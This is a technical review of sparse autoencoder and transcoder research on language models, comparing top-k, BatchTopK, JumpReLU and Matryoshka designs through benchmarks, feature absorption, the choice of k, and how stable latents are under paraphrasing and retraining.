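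The designs so far all reconstruct an activation vector from one point in the model. A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder structure, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones.

A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. It has a set of latents at every layer, and each latent can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. A feature that persists through many layers then needs only one latent instead of a copy in each. The design needs many parameters because each layer's latents have a separate decoder matrix for every layer they write to, which adds up to 666 matrices in a 36-layer model.

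Earlier cross-layer transcoders used JumpReLU, which requires a search for a suitable sparsity penalty. Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, so *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the latents of all L layers and keeps the L × k with the highest scores for each token, rather than k in each layer. A latent's score is its value multiplied by the combined length of its decoder directions, so it measures the total size of what the latent would add to the reconstructions. Each token has exactly L × k active latents, and no threshold is needed after training.

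They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, using 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token. The error in the table is normalised MSE averaged over layers.

| Design | Active latents | Error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |
| Top-k within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
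| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |

Sharing the budget across layers lowered the average error by only 0.57 percentage points compared with a fixed budget per layer. Under the fixed budget, every layer had 10 active latents. Sharing moved them towards the middle of the network, where the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and left 0.9 in the last layer. The error fell in 27 layers and rose in the last nine. In layers 15 to 19, which are the hardest to reconstruct, it fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Early layers also received more latents than their low error would suggest, probably because a latent there can help reconstruct every later layer.

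BatchTopK had the lowest error in training but lost its lead once thresholds replaced the batch rule. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each latent, using only the batches in which that latent had been active. Its values were unusually high in those batches, so the thresholds were too high and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had used one threshold for all latents, which largely avoids this bias because BatchTopK keeps some values in every batch. The result therefore reflects how the thresholds were set more than a weakness in BatchTopK.

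Better reconstruction also led to slightly more complete explanations. For 100 prompts, the group built graphs of how latents influenced the model's prediction, with error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The share of influence that passed from the input to the prediction entirely through latents was 0.617 for Cross-Layer TopK, 0.589 for JumpReLU and 0.577 for top-k within each layer. A higher share means that less of the computation is hidden in error nodes, but it doesn't show that the latents are interpretable or that the language model computes its answer the way the graph shows.

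Fixing the total number of active latents also made training faster. Processors could exchange only the 360 active latents for each token, and a step took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03. Much of the speed-up came from dividing the decoder among processors differently, which nearly halved the step time even without sparse computation. Top-k within each layer also fixes the number of active latents, so it should benefit too.

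Zhuo's group also found that, with 10 active latents per layer, the error fell as m^(−0.16) for widths m between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer. At the largest width, it fell as k^(−0.13) for k between 5 and 20 active latents per layer. Doubling the width therefore removed about 11% of the error, and doubling k removed about 9%.

They describe these exponents as of the same order as those implied by the 2024 law for GPT-4. Over the same ranges, the total error in that law falls roughly as n^(−0.07) and k^(−0.14). The exponents for k agree well, but the one for width is more than twice as large for the transcoder. The GPT-4 law has a width exponent of −0.16 at k = 32, but it applies only to the error above the floor. Close agreement would have been surprising, since a transcoder predicts MLP outputs instead of copying the residual stream, and latents from earlier layers help reconstruct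 later ones. The transcoder's widths span only a factor of four, too narrow a range to show whether its error has a floor.

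## Independent benchmarks and the choice of k

Gao and colleagues compared activation functions mainly by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activation vectors and preserved the language model's predictions. The ranking changed when later benchmarks compared the same designs on other tasks. Related work also found that a bad choice of k, the one setting that top-k leaves to the user, can make the latents worse even when the reconstruction error is low.

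### SAEBench

*SAEBench*, led by Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, trained more than 200 autoencoders on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The architectures were ReLU, top-k, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, a ReLU design whose penalty moves gradually from L1 towards L0. The autoencoders had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. All of them trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. *SAEBench* then scored them on eight measures.

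| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then use the description to pick out text that activates it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately the best latent, or the best few, can classify texts by properties such as language or profession |
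| Feature absorption | How much of a general feature sits in more specific latents instead of its own |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) but not others (the language people speak there) |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, corrects a classifier of professions that had learned to rely on it |
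| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category and no others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents makes the model fail questions on dangerous biology but keep its other knowledge |

These autoencoders are undertrained by the standard of Gao's group at OpenAI, which needed 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens for convergence at similar widths. This may matter less than it seems, because when *SAEBench* tracked top-k and ReLU autoencoders during training, many scores were most of the way to their final values by 50 million tokens.

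### Absorption in a latent for words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered feature absorption while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents spelling. They trained a logistic regression classifier, or probe, to read a word's first letter from the model's activation vectors, and looked for latents that did the same. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell and the probe classified correctly.

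Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model used this information, the group removed latent 1085 and measured how much the model still preferred S to other letters. The preference fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they first deleted the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 had therefore taken over the "starts with S" feature from latent 6510 on this word, and someone relying on latent 6510 to find words that start with S would miss this one without knowing it.

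The cause is the same as in the comma example, where one active latent represents what would otherwise take two. In the group's artificial data, an autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones.

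*SAEBench* turns this into a score. For each word, it adds up how much the main latents for the first letter contribute along the probe's direction, and does the same for all the other active latents:

    absorption = others / (others + main)

For "short", the main latent contributes nothing, so the score is 1. A word scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole feature, and 0.25 if they contribute 3 units and the other latents contribute 1. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. At the default settings, any other latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts, so chance overlaps between directions may inflate the score.

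The differences between designs are too large for such overlaps to explain fully. At an L0 of 40 and a width of about 65,000, Bussmann and colleagues measured 0.05 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

### Lower error, worse latents

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction on *SAEBench*'s loss recovered measure, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs scored about the same, but p-annealing and ReLU still scored lower.

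Matryoshka autoencoders led on five of the eight measures (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), although their reconstruction was middling. Their advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above that. They had no advantage on SCR in the smaller Pythia model. The team suspects that Pythia represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

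The plain ReLU design was worst on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But it was competitive on unlearning, and ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best score of all when the probe could use only one latent. Most comparisons stop at an L0 of 200, so they would have missed this result.

Widening the dictionary also had mixed effects. In Gao's tests, every measure of quality generally improved. In *SAEBench*, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved, but absorption got worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka), and most designs did worse on SCR.

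Top-k's strongest results are on reconstruction error at a given sparsity, the measure researchers used to select it. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so a design that prevents it does slightly worse on this measure. A small gain in reconstruction at the same L0 is therefore weak evidence of better latents, and may even come from worse ones.

### Noise in the benchmark

*SAEBench* is independent of OpenAI, but Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both it and the paper on Matryoshka, one of the designs it ranks. Chanin, another *SAEBench* co-author, has since found faults in two of the measures that favour Matryoshka. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise.

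The noise varied greatly between measures. The TPP score from removing 50 latents averaged 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, could distinguish autoencoders whose single-latent scores differed by 0.004.

TPP and SCR were noisy, but more seriously, both scores fell as training went on when the test removed 500 latents, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Even with 10 latents removed, SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK autoencoders Chanin followed. On artificial data with known features, SCR with many latents removed was negatively correlated with how well the autoencoder had recovered those features. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

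Matryoshka's lead therefore rests on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The audit did not cover absorption, which measures one specific fault and which *SAEBench* tests only on first-letter tasks. RAVEL's overall score was among the least noisy, and the newer version of sparse probing distinguished Matryoshka from BatchTopK throughout training. The lead is probably real, but narrower than five wins out of eight suggests.

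*SAEBench* mostly can't detect smaller differences between sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. Many published improvements to sparse autoencoders are about as small as the differences between these variants, so a single run of *SAEBench* can't confirm them.

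### SynthSAEBench: features known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so every measure in *SAEBench* is indirect. *SynthSAEBench* replaces the model's activations with artificial vectors built from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Each vector contains 34 features on average. It is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a random strength, plus a fixed offset.

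The program imitates three properties that language model features probably have. Some features are much more common than others, many are weakly correlated, and two thirds are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is and its siblings are not, much as "dog" implies "animal" and excludes "bird". The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

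Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best. Their latents reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as detectors of their matching features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were less accurate and close to each other. Logistic regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, which shows that a linear detector can find these features. Because the data are sums of fixed directions by construction, the shortfall must come from the autoencoders and their training.

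Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, improved matching pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its recovery of the features. The method seems to exploit the overlaps. A stronger encoder can therefore narrow the amortisation gap without producing better latents.

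This ranking agrees with *SAEBench* that Matryoshka has the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and that BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal. The agreement is encouraging but partly built in, since Matryoshka autoencoders were designed for exactly this tree structure. The authors acknowledge that nobody knows how much hierarchy or correlation to include.

They also did not train plain top-k autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained them on the same artificial data and got nearly the opposite ranking. Their table gives the similarity between true features and the closest learned directions, where 1 is a perfect match.

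| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Korznikov's group reused the settings from their earlier experiment, and their similarity score does not measure whether a latent is active at the right times. The gap between top-k and BatchTopK is also suspiciously large. At k = 20, top-k explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%, whereas on language models the two are usually within a percentage point. The gap seems more likely to come from training settings that favored top-k than from a fundamental advantage of the design. Until someone trains all the designs under the same well-tuned settings, top-k's place in the ranking is uncertain.

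### What happens when k is too small

Researchers usually treat the choice of k as a trade-off between a simpler code at smaller values and a lower error at larger ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that k has a correct value, and that setting k below it corrupts the dictionary.

Their smallest experiment has five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned the five directions perfectly. When the researchers lowered the average to 1.8 and started from the correct dictionary, training moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the shared feature's direction. When they made the correlation negative, those four latents absorbed a negative amount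 of that direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a little of "not Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

An example with two features and k = 1 shows why training does this. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always with strength 1. If the latents match the features, the autoencoder has to omit one feature whenever both occur, so the squared error is 1 on those inputs and averages 0.4 overall. If the first latent instead mixes the features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, rescaled to length 1, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when feature 1 is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both occur, and the average drops to 0.15.

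The second latent is never active in the mixed solution. The error would be zero if the first latent matched feature 1 and the second pointed along the sum of the two features. That solution is absorption, since feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 here. Mixing at a low k is more general because it only requires that features sometimes occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features under the plain top-k rule. Suppose that latent i is active, feature j is present, and the rule has left out latent j. If latent i tilts towards feature j by a small amount ε, the squared error on such inputs falls by an amount roughly proportional to ε. On all other inputs, it rises in proportion to ε². If both features have strength 1 when active and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on the first kind of input and rises from 0 to 0.01 where feature j is absent.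 A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

The proof predicts that features will mix whenever they occur together, but uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments. This is probably because the proof has no offset b_pre. An offset can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, so training could exploit only the correlations between features.

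The proof implies a stricter requirement on k for top-k than for BatchTopK. For top-k, its condition holds if any input contains more than k features, so setting k to the average number of features per input is not enough. If five features each occur independently on 40% of inputs, the average is two, but 32% of inputs contain three or more. BatchTopK can use extra latents on those inputs, whereas top-k has to leave features out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain top-k but expect their BatchTopK results to carry over. The effect on top-k could be worse.

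### Why error curves favour the wrong dictionary

A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 present on average. With 11 active latents, the autoencoder learned all the features. With 18, it learned some mixed directions but still learned many features correctly. With 5, mixing affected every latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder by hand from the true directions and limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose latents were mixed. The trained autoencoder had the lower error at every L0 below 11. A researcher choosing between them on a standard plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

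This undermines comparisons at a fixed low L0, including many of those that established top-k. Top-k's lower error in those comparisons doesn't show whether its latents are better or worse than those of the designs it beat. The same problem weakens Cunningham's argument that smooth error curves mean no level of sparsity is uniquely correct. If mixing keeps the error low when L0 is too small, the curve can be smooth even though a correct L0 exists.

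### A diagnostic for k

With a real language model, the true number of features is unknown, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap more. The proposed diagnostic is the average overlap between all pairs of decoder directions:

    c_dec = average over pairs i, j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each contain 0.3 of a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of zero. In the experiment with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that the true features overlapped.

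They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On the Llama model, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply at the low end. In both cases, the sharp rise began once L0 fell just below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few latents also did best near that L0. Most openly available autoencoders whose L0 the researchers could find had an L0 below 100.

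The agreement between two unrelated measures is reasonable evidence that a very low L0 harms the latents, but weaker evidence for 200 in particular. On Gemma Scope autoencoders for the same Gemma model, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best value varied between letters. *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise, because a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while TPP and RAVEL scores were better at values above 400.

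Even one layer may not have a single correct L0. On Gemma, most latents overlapped less with typical inputs at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but some overlapped much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, handled a high L0 better than BatchTopK did.

### Can k be a matter of convenience?

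Choosing k freely is useful in practice because a small k leaves fewer latents to explain on each token, and different uses favour different values. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* lists direct control of L0 as an advantage of top-k over an L1 penalty, and suggests comparing designs by their curves of error against sparsity. If *Sparse but Wrong* is right, that control is also a risk, because top-k will keep to an unsuitable k and the reconstruction error won't reveal the problem. A weather model also has no ready-made set of labelled concepts to test latents against, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think c_dec is most useful in such cases.

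In the artificial data, too small a k damaged every latent, while too large a k left many of them correct. An autoencoder that started with 20 active latents and came down to the correct 11 during training learned the right features, but one that started with two and went up to 11 never fully recovered. This is another reason to start with a high k and lower it, a practice Makhzani and Frey introduced to keep latents alive. It doesn't justify an arbitrarily large final k, because rare features can disappear from the dictionary as k grows.

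Finding a good k takes away some of top-k's convenience, because the diagnostic requires training at several values of k and comparing the results, much like the search for λ that top-k was meant to end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A recent version of JumpReLU came closer to solving the problem on their artificial data, where its L0 settled near the correct value over a wide range of penalty strengths without anyone setting it.

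## Stability under rewording, retraining and random controls

*SAEBench* scores a dictionary on fixed texts, and most comparisons use a single training run. But someone who labels a latent usually wants to use it elsewhere, for example to monitor new text. The latent should therefore stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. If it corresponds to something in the language model, a second training run should produce it too, and it should score better than a latent with a random direction.

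### Paraphrased texts

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures *feature sensitivity*, the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that they kept the original meaning.

The researchers trained top-k autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small at every combination of three widths and three values of k, with three seeds per combination. The table gives the average sensitivity of the latents they call rare, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors.

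| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 made rare latents much less reliable, while changing the width had little effect. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. Latents active on more than half of the vectors nearly always stayed active when the text was paraphrased.

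Quadrupling the width left sensitivity almost unchanged, even though it lowers the average latent's frequency as much as dividing k by four does. This suggests that the decline in sensitivity does not arise just because a fixed frequency band covers a different part of the dictionary when k changes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that a k below the true number of features corrupts the dictionary, which is a reason to set k higher than most people do. But if Huang's result carries over to other models, a higher k also makes many latents more sensitive to wording.

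The "rare" latents were not especially rare. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, the average latent is active on about 1% of vectors, which is inside the "rare" band. About 8,800 of the 11,900 live latents were active on less than 0.5%, and the group excluded them because they had too few examples to measure reliably. Researchers widen dictionaries largely to find such latents, but this experiment did not measure their sensitivity.

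### Margins at the top-k cutoff

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to how close a latent's score is to the cutoff. A latent's *margin* is its score minus the highest score that the top-k rule rejects. If k = 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3.1 and 3.0, the second latent has a margin of 0.1. A paraphrase that lowers its score by 0.2 removes it from the code, even though the model still represents its feature almost as strongly.

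A larger k moves the cutoff down to where the scores are closer together. The last selected latent scored less than 0.01 above the first rejected one on 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128.

The researchers sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by their margin above the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. Across all eight groups, about half dropped out. One latent ranked 128th, with a margin of 0.022, on a sentence about a band that "transcends language". It fell to 155th on a paraphrase in which the band surpassed "language barriers".

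These percentages probably overstate the problem. The eight groups together contain almost exactly 128 latents for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every latent that the top-k rule selected. Many of those near the cutoff had negative scores, which the ReLU had already set to zero. The researchers also measured how well the margin separates latents that drop out from those that stay, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.73 on this layer and 0.75 to 0.85 on six others, whereas the eight groups would imply about 0.9.

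Wherever there is a cutoff, active latents close to it are bound to drop out more often than those far above it. In a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope, for example, 62% of the active latents nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

### Training the ranking to survive a paraphrase

The group then tried to fix the problem by adding an extra loss during training. For each latent active on a text, this loss penalised the autoencoder unless the latent's score on the paraphrase was at least 0.01 above a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff.

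On 1,712 held-out text pairs, this ranking loss raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555. Squared error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and the share of live latents barely changed. A cruder loss that widened the gap at the cutoff on every text quadrupled the squared error and made rare latents less stable.

The gain did not carry over well to other models. The ranking loss added 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93. On Gemma 2 9B it subtracted 0.8 points, a change within the noise.

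On GPT-2, the ranking loss raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text from 69.0% to 75.5%. In a control, it also raised the share that were active on a paraphrase of a different text, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from latents activating more readily on any text rather than tracking meaning better.

The 45.2% is also evidence of a weakness in the test, because latents that are active on at most 5% of ordinary vectors should rarely respond to an unrelated text. The figure is probably this high because Huang's group encoded the average of all the token activation vectors in a passage. Such an average may be quite unlike the single-token vectors on which the dictionary was mainly trained, so these experiments are only indirect evidence of how latents behave on individual tokens.

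Some latents should stop firing when a text is paraphrased. In one pair, "Former secretary of state" became "the ex-secretary of state", so a latent for the word "former" should switch off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some infrequent latents may correctly track wording or syntax, but they did not test whether the latents that dropped out represented concepts whose loss would matter to a person.

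### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of top-k autoencoders on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing that makes matched directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

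By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Agreement fell as width or k increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k autoencoders did.

The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character sequences inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

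*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 top-k autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent recurs. The paper calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the test ignores encoder directions. The models and widths also differ.

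| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |

As in the paraphrase test, a larger k improved reconstruction but made latents less stable. The L1 design was more stable than top-k even at a similar explained variance, but it needed almost three times as many active latents to reach that variance. More training helped, but about 8% of top-k latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

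### What the unstable latents represent

Unstable latents contribute less than stable ones to reconstruction and to the language model's next-token prediction. In separate tests, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction and then four times as many unstable ones, to account for unstable latents activating less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both.

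Unstable latents also tend to track surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents. A paraphrase would probably switch off latents for word fragments and punctuation, so some of the same latents may fail both tests, although neither group checked this directly.

Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but the region of activation space they cover together does. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for those of other runs nearly as well as for its own. Gerasimov's group think that training often finds the same region but divides it differently. For instance, if several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions can describe the plane about equally well, and the random seed can determine which set training finds.

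They confirmed that this can happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Top-k autoencoders found the first 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to cause instability, though instability in language models may also have other causes.

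Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about top-k. They report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between top-k dictionaries for a language model after matching, which does not mean that 80% of latents recur. On artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, top-k recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder.

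They also cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. It requires both to reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents, and no two different codes of that size to give the same vector. It also requires data built from a suitable collection of codes, whose size in the theorem is

    k × C(n, k)²

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For n = 16 and k = 3 this is 940,800, already more than the 50,000 examples in Song's experiment. For Gerasimov's dictionaries, with n = 16,384 and k = 64, it has more than 360 digits. Smaller collections may be enough, as the experiment suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real autoencoders also leave some error, so the theorem shows that a unique answer is possible in principle, not that training on a language model will reach it.

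### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

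| Training vectors | BatchTopK latents shared with reference | ReLU latents shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 25 million training vectors, the language model predicted text almost as well with the dictionary's reconstructions as with the reference dictionary's. Sparse probing scores were similar even at 5 million. Two dictionaries can therefore score nearly the same on these measures even when few of their latents match closely.

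Weaker matches are common but are poor evidence that two latents represent the same feature. At 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder directions of 67% of the BatchTopK latents matched the same latent in the reference, but the average similarity between matched decoder directions was only 0.45. In one pair of ReLU latents with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

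Even the stricter figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. A second reference run on 500 million vectors would have shown how much agreement to expect when data is not the limit, but the experiment didn't include one.

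### Is there a canonical set of units?

More data and better training could in principle make all runs learn the same dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether that dictionary would be the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different widths.

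To test whether a smaller autoencoder's dictionary was complete, researchers added latents from a larger one. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, adding it usually lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. If the dictionary already had a similar latent, adding another usually raised the error, because the reconstruction then counted the same component twice.

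"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be split into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts it found often resembled latents in smaller dictionaries, so some latents in a wider dictionary combine concepts that a narrower one represents separately.

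Sparsity explains why this happens. Suppose the inputs are coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every input with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active at a time. A top-k autoencoder with k = 1 would have to learn the nine combinations to reconstruct every input exactly, even if the language model handled colour and shape separately. The best dictionary therefore depends on k and the width as well as on the model.

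Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments show that widening a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to find them, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. The Einstein example is weaker evidence about the model itself, because if the model represents Einstein partly through the direction for scientists, a latent that accurately captures this representation will also have a component along that direction.

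### Different samples or different descriptions

Latents can differ between runs without being wrong. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on small neural networks that solve physics equations. The average similarity between matched directions from different seeds was only about 0.35. The paper describes these as "different but equally valid decompositions", but comparing directions can't show that both are valid, since two badly trained dictionaries would also disagree.

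One version of this reply is that the language model has more features than any dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different sample of them. The interpretable latents that appear in only one of two runs support this. But the sampling can't be close to uniform. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight further runs. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some latents recur almost every time and others hardly ever, so the sampling account works only if there is a very large pool of features, each with only a small chance of being found in any given run.

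The other explanation is that different dictionaries use different directions to describe the same thing, as with several features in a plane. Gerasimov's group found recurring regions that support this for many unstable latents. If this explanation is right, the region is a property of the language model, but the individual latents depend partly on the seed.

A latent can be useful under either version. Someone who wants to detect medical text can test a latent on labelled examples, whether or not another run would have found it. Instability is much more damaging to claims about everything a model represents. For example, the lack of a deception latent in a dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no such feature, because another seed might have produced such a latent.

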